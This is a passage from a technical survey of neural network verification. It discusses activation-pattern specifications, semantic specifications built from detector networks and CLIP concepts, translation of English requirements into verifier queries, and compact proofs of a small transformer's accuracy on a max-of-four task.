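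The time savings are hard to interpret. The cases for properties 2 and 3 ran in parallel, and the last column gives the time for the longest job rather than total computing time. Gopinath and colleagues also did not try cutting A into boxes without patterns, and doing so might have saved almost as much time. Reluplex is also much slower than today's best verifiers, which can now handle networks of this size with little help.

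Some recent verifiers generate activation patterns while searching instead of learning them from data. *BernBRS* (2026) describes a branch-and-bound method for finding which inputs lead to a target set of outputs. Its branches are activation patterns, each of which restricts units to intervals. The program bounds the output for each pattern, then either certifies the pattern or splits it into smaller ones.

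### One pattern for a whole class

Geng and colleagues looked for a single activation pattern, across all layers, that would describe most images of a digit. The pattern requires a unit to be on if it was on for at least a fraction δ of the digit's training images, requires it to be off if it was off for at least that fraction, and otherwise ignores it. Lowering δ constrains more units, so fewer images match the pattern.

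| δ | Test images that fit their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image fitting another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 of 10,000 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The patterns for δ = 1.00 are too loose to be specifications. For any two digits, the researchers could construct an input that fitted both patterns. The network gives each input only one answer, so at most one of the ten rules could be true. With δ = 0.99, they proved that no input fits two patterns. For digit 1, they also used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network classifies every input that fits the pattern as a 1. This proof isn't limited to a perturbation radius, but the paper reports one like it only for digit 1. The pattern fits 84% of the test images of a 1. The paper's abstract gives this figure for the whole dataset, but the average over the ten digits is 78%.

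They also combined patterns with boxes, proving the prediction only for inputs that lie within ε of an image and also fit the pattern for its class. Seven digit images had counterexamples at ε = 0.05, but with the patterns for δ = 0.99, the verifier proved the prediction for six of them at ε = 0.3. For seven CIFAR-10 photographs and a network with 2,568 ReLU units, the best patterns allowed three proofs at ε = 0.12, ten times the competition's radius, although each proof ruled out only one wrong class. The original counterexamples were still inside the boxes, but the new specification excluded them because they did not fit the pattern, so the networks themselves were no more robust than before.

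### Smaller patterns that cover more

A pattern with hundreds of units probably contains many that the proof doesn't need. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes these units with the deletion algorithm that VeriX uses on pixels. The table compares the patterns before and after removal for three digits and for a small network that diagnoses breast cancer.

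| Class | Units before | Test cases covered before | Units after | Test cases covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 102 | 81.4% | 31 | 95.3% |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | 93 | 80.3% | 32 | 94.4% |

The digit patterns took more than 700 verifier calls each. Releasing random groups of units took about 30 calls and still gave patterns that covered about 93% of the test images.

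These coverage figures may overstate what the verifier proved. Geng and colleagues describe their goal as global robustness, but their definition also accepts a pattern that works only within a box around a reference image, and they don't specify which kind of proof their experiments used. If the proofs were confined to boxes, most of the covered images would lie outside them. They also estimate that the region for digit 4 grew by a factor of 10⁹. In 784 dimensions, that is equivalent to widening each pixel's range by less than 3%.

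The gain in coverage can be seen on a two-dimensional slice of ACAS Xu, in the area where the network advises a weak left turn. Boxes around three reference points covered 4.2% of this area. A single pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.4%. Dropping unnecessary units from the pattern raised this to 32.4%, which still left about two-thirds of the area without a proof.

### Does the region deserve its label?

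A bad pattern can waste a sound verifier's time but can't lead to a false proof, just like a misleading attribution used as a search hint. This matters because rules that fit the training data perfectly often fail on new inputs. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman learned rules to predict whether CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, would classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. They had 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images. Both rules they report were 100% precise on the training data. On new images, the rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time, and the rule for errors was right 36% of the time. They did not try to prove either rule.

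Proved rules can be narrow or trivial. The new version of Prophecy proves a rule only for inputs inside a box that encloses the training images that fit the rule. In one example, it took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covered 78% of the fives in held-out data. But the rule is about a layer of ten units, which appear to be the network's scores for the ten digits, and it mostly requires the score for 5 to be high and the others low. A rule for the digit 2, based on an earlier layer of 32 units, would have been more informative, but after 20 minutes the verifier had ruled out only six of the nine wrong answers and timed out on the other three.

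As with VeriX, even a proved and informative rule describes only what the network does, which may be wrong. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues derived a pattern and a box of similar images from an image of a 1 that their network mistook for a 2, and the network labels those images 2 as well. Geng and colleagues call their pattern for the digit 1 a candidate machine-checkable definition of the digit, but a network trained to label every 7 as a 1 could also have a provable pattern for "1".

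Some of the inputs in a pattern's region may not be digits. The inputs that share the state of every unit form a convex region, so any blend of two images in the region is also in it. If a 1 that leans left and a 1 that leans right share all their states, the X-shaped image halfway between them does too. Because the network is linear on the region, it classifies the X as a 1 if it classifies both originals as 1s. The test set contains only real digits, so it can't be used to measure how much of the region consists of such inputs.

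Running the network on a test image already gives its answer for that image. The proof adds a guarantee about the other inputs in the region, but it doesn't show that the prediction is robust, because the image may lie so close to the region's edge that a tiny change moves it outside. A system could instead reject inputs that don't fit any pattern. Geng and colleagues tested this on VGG-19, an image classifier too large for them to verify, and the patterns excluded every adversarial example they generated. But each pattern also excluded about 60% of the training images of its own class, and the attacks were designed only to change the prediction, without also trying to fit the pattern.

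People can sometimes judge whether a rule derived from an activation pattern is valid. From a pattern in ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues derived the rule that, at a certain distance and certain angles, the network advises "clear of conflict" regardless of the two aircraft's speeds. Experts on the system confirmed that the rule was valid and new to them. They could judge it because it was about distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can judge in the same way whether 491 particular units should imply the digit 1, and the list would be useless for another network, whose units would do different things. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) proposes using existing algorithms for managing computer systems to derive specifications for networks that do the same task. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and engineers can check them against what they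 know about the task.

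## Stating specifications in human concepts

An engineer who wants a car to slow down for stop signs needs a specification about stop signs, not pixels or units. But the car's network takes pixel values as input, so a verifier needs a condition on those values that separates images with a stop sign from those without one. This condition is hard to write because a stop sign can appear at any position, size and angle, in any light, and may be partly hidden by a branch. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could write it could use it to detect stop signs directly, without machine learning.

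This difficulty may be one reason most published proofs are about small pixel changes. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning models, describes the field as still centred on robustness and urgently in need of more expressive specification languages. Researchers have tried using other trained models to supply the missing definitions, but a proof that uses such a definition is only as meaningful as the model that supplies it.

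### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues train a separate network, g, to recognise stop signs, and let the specification refer to it. If f is the network that controls the car, the requirement becomes "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate". In their specification language, NESAL, it has three parts:

{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The top line requires both networks to receive the same image. The middle line names their outputs, and the bottom line gives the condition the outputs must meet.

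To check the formula, their program writes both networks as constraints and adds the condition that would violate it, which is that g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". If the constraints have no solution, the property holds for every image. Two networks that share an input can be written as one larger set of constraints, so Xie and colleagues could use Marabou, the verifier behind VeriX, with only small changes.

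For example, suppose that a positive answer from the two-input network in the first section is the command to slow down, and that the detector is a single unit, ReLU(x2 − 0.3), which accepts an input when its output is above 0. The joint query asks for x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 such that:

- z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and z3 = ReLU(x2 − 0.3)
- z3 > 0
- z1 − z2 + 0.5 < 0.8

No inputs satisfy these constraints, so the network slows down whenever the detector accepts. If the detector's threshold were 0.1 instead of 0.3, (0, 0.2) would be a counterexample. The error could be in either network, and only a person who knows whether (0, 0.2) really shows the concept can tell which.

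Until recently, the standard format for verification queries, VNN-LIB, could describe only one network at a time, so users had to merge f and g into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then checks a different file from the ones that run in the product. Their new version allows a query to include several networks and conditions on hidden layers. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, and that the tools could handle most of them.

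### Proofs that may be empty

Xie and colleagues tested the method on tiny networks that classified handwritten digits and German traffic signs, not on driving controllers. For the signs, they shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels and used a classifier with three hidden layers of 12 units and detectors with three layers of five. The property closest to the stop-sign requirement was that if the detector for a class accepts an image, the classifier chooses that class. It did not restrict the input, so a proof would cover every possible image.

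The program proved this property for all ten kinds of sign in all five repetitions of the experiment. For digits, it found a counterexample for every query except one, which reached the 30-minute limit. The researchers believe the property held for signs because the images had low resolution.

Another possibility is that some detectors never accepted any image. An if-then statement is true when its "if" part is never met, so a detector that rejects every image makes the property true of any classifier. A network with five units per layer could easily learn to do this when the sign it should recognise is rare in its training data. The paper doesn't report the detectors' accuracy. Using the verifier to find an image that the detector accepts would rule out this explanation, and a test on labelled signs would show how accurate the detector is.

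A detector may also accept images that people can't recognize as anything, which makes counterexamples hard to use. Xie and colleagues address this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input but does so poorly when the input is unfamiliar. Their formula applies only to images that the autoencoder rebuilds within a chosen error. They used this formula to check whether classifiers were always confident on familiar images, and found counterexamples for every network. The two they show look like digits, whereas those found without the autoencoder were often random noise. This approach is useful for debugging, but it adds another network that the user has to trust.

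### Borrowing concepts from a vision-language model

Training a detector for every concept requires many labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead takes its concepts from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP converts each image or caption into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and its training makes the embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The paper defines "metallic" by averaging the embeddings of many captions that mention a metallic object. The closer an image's embedding is to the direction of this average, the more strongly the image shows the concept.

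They tested a ResNet18 classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as truck, car and frog, with 96.7% accuracy. The last layer, called the head, computes the class scores from a list w of 512 numbers, and the rest of the network, called the encoder, produces that list. The researchers translated w into CLIP's embedding space with

r(w) = Mw + d

They chose the matrix M and the vector d to make r(w) as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. On test images, the translation accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings.

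A typical specification is

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > wings

This means that whenever the classifier answers "truck", r(w) must be closer in direction to "wheels" than to "wings". The specification is about which concepts are present when the classifier gives that answer, not which ones cause it, because the head might ignore the part of w that represents wheels. Mangal and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe such statements as checks that the classifier is right for the right reasons.

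The check is fast because all the conditions are linear. If u_wheels and u_wings are the two concept directions, scaled to length 1, then "wheels > wings" means

r(w) · (u_wheels − u_wings) > 0

The length of r(w) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves a linear condition on w. The head is a single linear layer, so "the classifier predicts truck" is also a set of linear conditions on w. A solver can look for a violation in seconds without analysing the encoder, which contains nearly all of the network.

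The solver also needs a region to search. For each class, Mangal and colleagues built a box that lets each of the 512 numbers in w range from its lowest to its highest value among the images the classifier assigned to that class. They made smaller boxes from only the correctly classified images, and even smaller ones from images that shared an activation pattern, which they found with the method of Gopinath and colleagues. A proof for a box covers every image whose w falls inside it, and a user can run the encoder to check whether a new image is covered.

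The results were mostly negative. The researchers tested only orderings that held for more than 95% of the training images, but even these orderings held throughout only small regions. Three of the smallest boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, met every specification, but each contained a single point, so the proof established no more than running the network on one image would have. When the researchers used CLIP itself as the classifier, they found counterexamples in every case, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average in each dimension.

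Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any image. Suppose the 512 numbers varied independently and contributed equally to the comparison between two concepts. Moving each of them a quarter of a standard deviation in the worst direction would shift the result by about 5.7 of its own standard deviations (0.25 × √512). Real images would almost never produce such a large shift, but the box includes points that do. Mangal and colleagues also attribute many violations to noise in the region.

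Even a successful proof would hold only for the concepts as CLIP and the translation represent them. In one example, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP also chose "ship" when given the classifier's translated embedding, but recognised a plane when given the image directly. The translation may have been poor, or the classifier may have misread the image, and a proof about r(w) can't show which happened. Labels for features inside language models can be similarly unreliable, as a later section describes.

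Several of the same researchers later used the concepts to detect misclassifications and deliberate attacks, a task that tolerates errors. Their method, described in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), compares the concepts in a new image with those typical of the classifier's right and wrong answers. It was about 80% accurate and provides no guarantee, but it works on the full classifier with ordinary images.

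### From a sentence to a query

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg et al., 2026) lets users write specifications in English. A user might require that the network classify a bird the same way even if something covers its beak. A language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and chooses the change from a list of nine, which includes removing the object, adding noise and increasing brightness. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, draws a box around the beak. If the user approves the box, the program writes a local robustness query in which only the pixels inside the box can change, and sends the query to an ordinary verifier.

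The researchers tested the translation on a network that assesses credit applications and on a ResNet18 that distinguishes 200 bird species, and judged the results by hand. The ranges below cover two language models and several settings.

| Step | Credit applications | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the object or attribute | 98% | 85–98% |
| Identify the requested change | 98–100% | 95–98% |
| Locate it in the input | 100% | 23–55% |

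Locating an attribute in credit applications is trivial because each attribute, such as age, is always in the same column. For birds, the best setting found the right part of the image only 55% of the time. At least one of the four settings succeeded in 83% of cases, but someone would have to choose the right one for each image. The researchers describe a version for sound recordings but have not built it. They also don't report how many of the queries a verifier could prove.

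If the pixels inside the box may take any value in a given range, a box that is too large makes the query harder to prove, but a successful proof still covers the beak. A box that misses half the beak is worse, because the proof can be valid without covering what the user asked about. The approval step should catch many of these mistakes, but it requires a person to look at every image.

The translation can also lose part of the meaning even when every step works as intended. When a user asks that the bird be "classified correctly", the generated query requires only that the prediction stay the same. The bird classifier is 74.6% accurate, so for about a quarter of images the query would test whether a wrong answer is stable. Another example in the paper concerns applicants younger than 50, but the language model is instructed to give only an attribute and one of three changes ("increase",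 "decrease" or "change"), which leaves no place for the number 50. Elboher and colleagues write that their interface doesn't sacrifice soundness, which is true of the verifier's answer to the query, but the query may not match the user's sentence.

Other translators have the same problem. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that turns English requirements into linear temporal logic, a language for describing how systems behave over time. A checker confirmed that 86% of its formulas were satisfiable, meaning that some behaviour could meet them, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formulas. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a generated specification can be consistent and still fail to capture the requirement. They recommend using language models only to propose specifications and independent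 tools to check them. Such tools can compare a formula with another formula or with the system's behaviour, but a person still has to decide whether the formula expresses what the user wanted.

The English interface doesn't solve the original stop-sign problem either, because every query starts from one image. It could prove that noise on the sign in a particular photograph doesn't change the network's output, but not that the car slows down for stop signs in general.

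### What a detector that misses 2% of stop signs can guarantee

Suppose a verifier has proved that f decelerates whenever g detects a stop sign, and tests show that g detects 98% of stop signs. The proof covers every image in which g detects a stop sign, but it doesn't cover the 2% of stop signs that g missed in the test. On those images f could do anything, including accelerate.

The theorem and the test together give a statistical bound on f's failure rate. Because f can fail only on signs that g misses, its failure rate on stop signs is at most g's miss rate on the same images. The 2% miss rate is an estimate. If g missed 20 of 1,000 test signs, its true miss rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%, provided the test signs are representative of those on the road.

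A valid proof about the small network can coexist with a real failure. Suppose an input shows a stop sign when x2 is at least 0.25, but the detector accepts only inputs with x2 above 0.3. The detector then misses 6.7% of the signs in the unit square. At (0, 0.26), the network's output is 0.76, below the threshold of 0.8, so it fails to slow down for a real sign. The network fails this way for 0.17% of signs, all of which the detector misses.

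Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between real-world properties and lists of numbers the embedding gap. In their scheme, a complete argument proves a property of the network, then shows that it implies a property of real objects, and then shows that this property makes the whole system safe. For stop signs, nobody can prove the second step, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a stop sign. That step has to rest on measurements and assumptions instead.

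| Specification | Proved | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector network | The controller slows down for every image the detector accepts | Share of stop signs the detector recognises | Test images resemble those on the road |
| Concepts from CLIP | The ordering of concepts holds throughout a box of embeddings | Fit of the translation, and how often the ordering holds on test images | CLIP's directions match what people mean by the words |
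| English sentence | The prediction survives every allowed change to the chosen pixels | Accuracy of the language model and the object detector | The user notices wrong boxes, and the allowed change matches the request |

Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, because networks trained on the same images may miss the same things. If neither network has learned to recognise signs covered in snow, the verifier will find no counterexample among those signs. The researchers also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply detectors, so that a car maker wouldn't define its own test.

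### Partial semantic guarantees or exact pixel-level ones

The main advantage of a semantic guarantee is that it covers new images. A pixel-level proof holds exactly within its box of pixel values, but Geng and colleagues found that new images of handwritten digits rarely fall inside such a box. A theorem that applies to 98% of stop signs is much closer to what the engineer wanted, even though the 98% figure comes from a test.

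The bound on f's failure rate adds little by itself, since a tester could run f on the same 1,000 signs and count its failures. The proof is more useful when conditions change. If fog raises g's miss rate to 10%, f's failure rate can't exceed 10%. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from f must also hide it from g. A testing body could also measure one detector carefully and use it to verify many controllers, including each retrained version.

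But the missing 2% is unlikely to be a random sample. A detector tends to miss signs that are dirty, distant or badly lit, and the controller is likely to struggle with the same ones. With a pixel-level proof, users can tell exactly which inputs are covered. With a semantic proof, they can check whether g accepts an image, but if it doesn't, they can't tell whether the image has no sign or the detector missed one.

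The detector's false alarms also affect the controller, because the theorem requires f to decelerate for every image that g accepts, including those without a stop sign. If g wrongly accepts one frame in 1,000 and the camera takes 30 frames per second, a controller that meets the specification will issue an unnecessary command to slow down every 33 seconds on average. Training f to ignore these false alarms would improve its driving but make the proof fail.

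A designer who has a good detector could also put it in the car and decelerate whenever it accepts an image, whatever f outputs. The combined system would then meet the specification without any proof about f. Zheng and colleagues favour a related approach, in which a monitor checks the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when a safety condition fails. Proving the property of f would make more sense if the detector were too slow to run in the car. But at present, any detector small enough for a joint query is also small enough to run there, so the override seems the better choice for stop signs. An override can't enforce a requirement such as "wheels > wings", because that requirement concerns the network's internal representation and there is no safe action to switch to.

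## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from an account of its mechanism

The proofs in the previous section relied on a second model to define a stop sign, because nobody can write an exact definition. Other tasks can be defined in one line, and for those the hard part is the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose such a task, outputting the largest of four numbers. They trained 151 small transformers on it, worked out how the networks find the answer, and used that explanation to shorten proofs of how often the answer is right.

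These theorems are about the full network and cover every possible input, rather than a small box around one input. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't invalidate the proof, as with a misleading attribution or activation pattern.

### The theorem and the length of its proof

An input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ such lists, or about 16.8 million. Training used 384,000 random lists for each network, less than 2.5% of the total. The networks' true accuracy averages 0.9992, which means about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

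Each theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here t is a random list, l is its true maximum, and M(t) is the network's answer. The score f is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its average, E, is the network's accuracy. The number b is a guaranteed minimum for that accuracy. The same form would work with a different score, or with inputs that are not all equally likely.

The proof consists of a program, C, and a mathematical argument. C takes a network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number is never above the true accuracy for any network of this design. Nobody has to repeat the argument for each network, and running C on a particular network gives b, the lower bound on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run, which is much longer than the written argument. They don't count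 the work of finding the explanation, because nobody has to repeat it to check the result.

A program that always returns 0 meets this definition but is useless. At the other extreme, a program can run the network on all 16.8 million lists and return the exact accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about the network can also run it on half the lists and count the rest as wrong, which guarantees an accuracy of about 50% with half the computation. An explanation is useful only if it guarantees a higher accuracy than this method does for the same amount of computation.

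Gross and colleagues wrote the mathematical arguments by hand, without a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs), and some arguments for the shorter proofs are only sketched. They also leave the difference between real numbers and the rounded numbers computers use to future work.

### Attending to the largest number and copying it

The networks have about 8,300 weights each, a single attention head and no ReLU units. An attention head is the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input. Here it works as follows:

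- Each of the four numbers gets an attention score, which can depend on its value, its position and the last number in the list.
- The network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives four weights that add up to 1.
- Each number adds points to the 64 possible answers, in proportion to its weight.
- The last number also adds some points directly, without going through the attention head, and the answer with the most points wins.

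Apart from the effects of position, three 64-by-64 tables describe all of this. The attention table gives each number's score for every possible last number. The copying table gives the points each number adds to each answer, and the direct table gives the extra points from the last number.

The researchers found that the attention score rises steadily with the size of the number, by 1.24 per step on average, and hardly depends on the last number in the list. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Attending to a number then raises its score as the answer by about 22 points more than the average wrong answer's. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01% of lists.

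In the list 20, 50, 48, 31, the 50 gets 92% of the attention and the 48 gets nearly all the rest, so 50 wins easily. The list 50, 49, 49, 49 is much harder. The 50 gets 53% of the attention and the three 49s together get 47%. If each number adds 22 points to its own answer, 50 leads by only about 1.5 points, and the direct table, whose entries are around 2.5, could reverse the result.

### Checking triples instead of whole lists

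The first shortcut avoids checking lists that mix several smaller numbers. Fix the largest number m, the last number q and one wrong answer w. For a number t, let a(t) be its attention score and v(t) the lead it would give w over m if it got all the attention. Let D be the lead that w gets from the direct table. Ignoring position, the total lead of w is D plus the weighted average of v(t). Multiplying by the sum of the e^a(t) terms, which is positive, shows that the network prefers m to w exactly when

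Σ e^a(t) · (v(t) + D) < 0

where the sum runs over the four numbers in the list. Each number therefore adds a fixed amount to the sum, whatever the other numbers are.

Suppose m is 50, q is 10 and the amounts are −20 for 50, +3 for 48, +1 for 47 and 0 for 10. The amounts for the list 50, 48, 48, 10 add up to −14, and those for 50, 47, 47, 10 add up to −18. The amounts for the mixed list 50, 48, 47, 10 add up to −16, halfway between the two. If the network is right on both lists with a repeated number, it must also be right on the mixed one.

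The program therefore only has to check lists made from the largest number, the last number and copies of one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, such triples, each with a few variants for the number of copies. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values. A number's position in the list does have a small effect in the real networks, so the program assumes the least favourable order for each triple.

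The program then counts the lists it has covered. If 45 of the 50 numbers below 50 pass the test for a given last number, the network is guaranteed to be right on all 45² = 2,025 pairs made from them. The program counts the other 475 pairs as wrong, although the network may be right on many of them. The guaranteed accuracy averages 0.9531.

In the 2025 interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that the only insight this proof requires is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number.

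The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million. Gross and colleagues estimate 2⁴⁷ for brute force, which looks too high because it implies 8 million operations per list for a network with 8,300 weights. About 2¹⁶ per list should be enough. Even at that rate, 2²⁵ operations would check only 512 lists, enough to guarantee an accuracy of just 0.003%.

The cubic proof saves more computation over brute force as the lists get longer. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average. It guarantees 94.1% for lists of five numbers and 91.4% for lists of ten.

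Sampling is a better way to estimate accuracy if that is the only goal. Testing a network on 512 random lists takes about as much work as the cubic proof, and if the network gets every list right, its accuracy is at least 99.4% with 95% confidence. But the proof also shows which lists it covers. Filan raised the worry that average accuracy is the wrong measure when a rare failure could be disastrous. Gross replied that the proof already sorts the inputs into cases and bounds each one, so a user can give the dangerous cases more weight without changing the method. The resulting bound may be much worse, however.

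### From triples to pairs

The next shortcut uses the finding that attention rises steeply with a number's size. If all the smaller numbers in a list are far enough below the largest, they get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter. The program can then assume the most harmful value and skip the rest.

In one of the networks, a smaller number does little harm to the right answer's lead if it is at least three steps below the largest. Attending to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of every other. If a smaller number got all the attention, it could typically put some wrong answer about 43 points ahead. A number one step below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, which reduces the harm to about 13 points and can still change the answer. The harm is about 1 point at three steps below and about 0.3 at four.

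The program therefore uses a minimum gap, typically between 1 and 5, for each combination of the largest number, the last number and how many numbers are smaller than the largest. A slow search finds the gaps in advance, and the proof only has to check that they work. About 7% of all lists have a smaller number inside the gap, and the program counts these as wrong.

A much larger loss comes from adding up worst cases that can't happen together. To save computation, the program may use the worst possible last number for each part of the calculation separately, even though each input has only one last number. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss with their "mean+diff trick".

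Suppose we want the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where each variable has two options:

| | f(x, y) | g(y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 or 11, depending on x | −10 or −9, depending on z |
| y = 2 | 0 or 1, depending on x | 0 or 1, depending on z |

The true minimum is 0, for either value of y. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, which is far too low because it uses y = 2 in f and y = 1 in g. We get a better bound by replacing f with its average over x, which is 10.5 when y = 1 and 0.5 when y = 2. The smallest value of this average plus g is 0.5. Since f is at most 0.5 below its average, the sum f + g is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This bound equals the true minimum, and we never had to consider all three variables together. In general, the bound is close to the true minimum as long as f depends only weakly on x.

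In the network, the last number serves as x, because the explanation implies that it has little effect on attention. The trick raises the guaranteed accuracy of this "sub-cubic" proof from 0.349 to 0.702, using about 2²¹ operations.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody understands

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They replace the parts of a network that the explanation treats as unimportant with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and check whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero in these networks, the average accuracy barely changed, going from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

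A proof has to replace the unexplained parts with the values that would do the most damage, which the researchers call pessimal ablation. It must show both that the explained parts work and that the unexplained parts can't interfere. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows, where a full account would describe the processes of growth and also establish that nothing in the body acts like a poison.

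Gross and colleagues measure how much of a network a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values that the program has to look up rather than derive. They call this total the unexplained dimensionality. For brute force, the total is 2³⁰, with one score for each of the 64 answers on each of the 64⁴ lists. The cubic proof looks up the three tables of 64 by 64 numbers and two small tables for position, which together hold 12,800 values, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

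A proof can also simplify the attention table. Any table of numbers is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column by one row, and each pattern's singular value measures its strength. In the attention table, the strongest pattern, which gives larger numbers more attention, has a singular value of about 7,800, and the next has about 13. The proof can therefore use the strongest pattern alone and allow for the error from leaving out the rest.

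| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention, careful error bound | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention, cheapest error bound | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 types of proof and found that shorter ones tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They take this as evidence that short proofs require understanding. The correlation partly follows from how the two quantities are measured, because looking up fewer values also takes fewer operations. Simplifying the attention table doesn't save work at this size, and would do so only with many more possible values.

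Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding give weaker guarantees, because every simplification loses some detail. But among proofs of the same type, a more accurate explanation gives a stronger guarantee. The researchers compared networks by the ratio of the strongest pattern in the attention table to the next strongest, which averages about 620. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, this ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. A network with a ratio of 750 would get a guarantee about five percentage points higher than one with a ratio of 490.

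That is moderate evidence that a proof's strength can measure how faithful an explanation is. Some relationship was inevitable, because this type of proof bases its allowance for error on the strength of the patterns it leaves out. For longer lists, the same ratio accounted for between 22% and 42% of the variation.

### Small errors that multiply

The network stores the attention table only as the product of four smaller weight matrices. Multiplying them in full takes a lot of computation as the number of possible values grows. A proof can use less computation by extracting the strongest patterns from each matrix, handling those exactly, and bounding the effect of the remainder, which is small and looks like random noise.

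*Compact Proofs*, the slides of a talk by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), compares four bounds on how much the leftovers could change the difference between two entries in the same row of one network's attention table.

| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | about 1.8 |
| Double the largest entry of the product | about 2.0 |
| Multiply some of the matrices and assume the worst for the rest | about 5.7 |
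| Assume the worst at every multiplication | about 97 |

Random errors mostly cancel, but a worst-case bound must cover the case where they all add up. Each entry in a product of these matrices can be a sum of 32 terms. If each term is either +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the sum is typically around 0.06 in size, while the worst case is 0.32, more than five times larger. Multiplying four matrices together takes three multiplications, and the gap between the typical and worst case grows with each one.

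Increasing a number by 1 changes an entry in the attention table by about 7, so an error of 1.8 is much too small to make the network attend more to 49 than to 50. An error of 97 could cancel almost 14 such steps, so the proof can't rule out that 37 gets as much attention as 50. Only about 40% of lists have a gap of 14 or more between the largest number and the others, and the program needs some margin beyond that. For this network, a proof that used the bound of 97 guaranteed an accuracy of 0.29.

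Gross and colleagues describe this result as trivial. That is a little harsh, since 29% is well above the 1 in 64 accuracy of random guessing, but the guarantee is too weak to rely on for a network that is right 99.9% of the time. Other methods do worse. The Frobenius norm, a standard measure of matrix size, gives a bound of 2,732 instead of 97. When the researchers bounded the leftover part of the direct table from its singular values alone, the guaranteed accuracy was a vacuous 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are presumably the lists that repeat a single number four times, where attention can't select a wrong number.

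The leftovers may not be pure noise either. When the researchers replaced the leftovers' entries with random values of similar size, the largest change was about 1.3, compared with 1.8 for the actual entries. They suspect that training tolerates larger errors for large numbers because the runner-up then tends to be further away. If so, part of the error has a structure that the explanation misses.

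For a network this small, the remedy is to multiply the matrices. Gross told Filan that this would be practical even in large networks, but not if there are ReLU units or other non-linear steps between the matrices. A proof would then have to consider all the ways those steps could interact, which can take as much work as running the network on every input. Gross has suggested retraining networks to suppress the noise, or giving up worst-case bounds for the parts that look random (the subject of the next section).

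### Modular addition and group operations

Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross have since applied the method to networks that use ReLU units to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier research had shown that such networks place the numbers around a circle, but had treated the ReLU layer as a black box.

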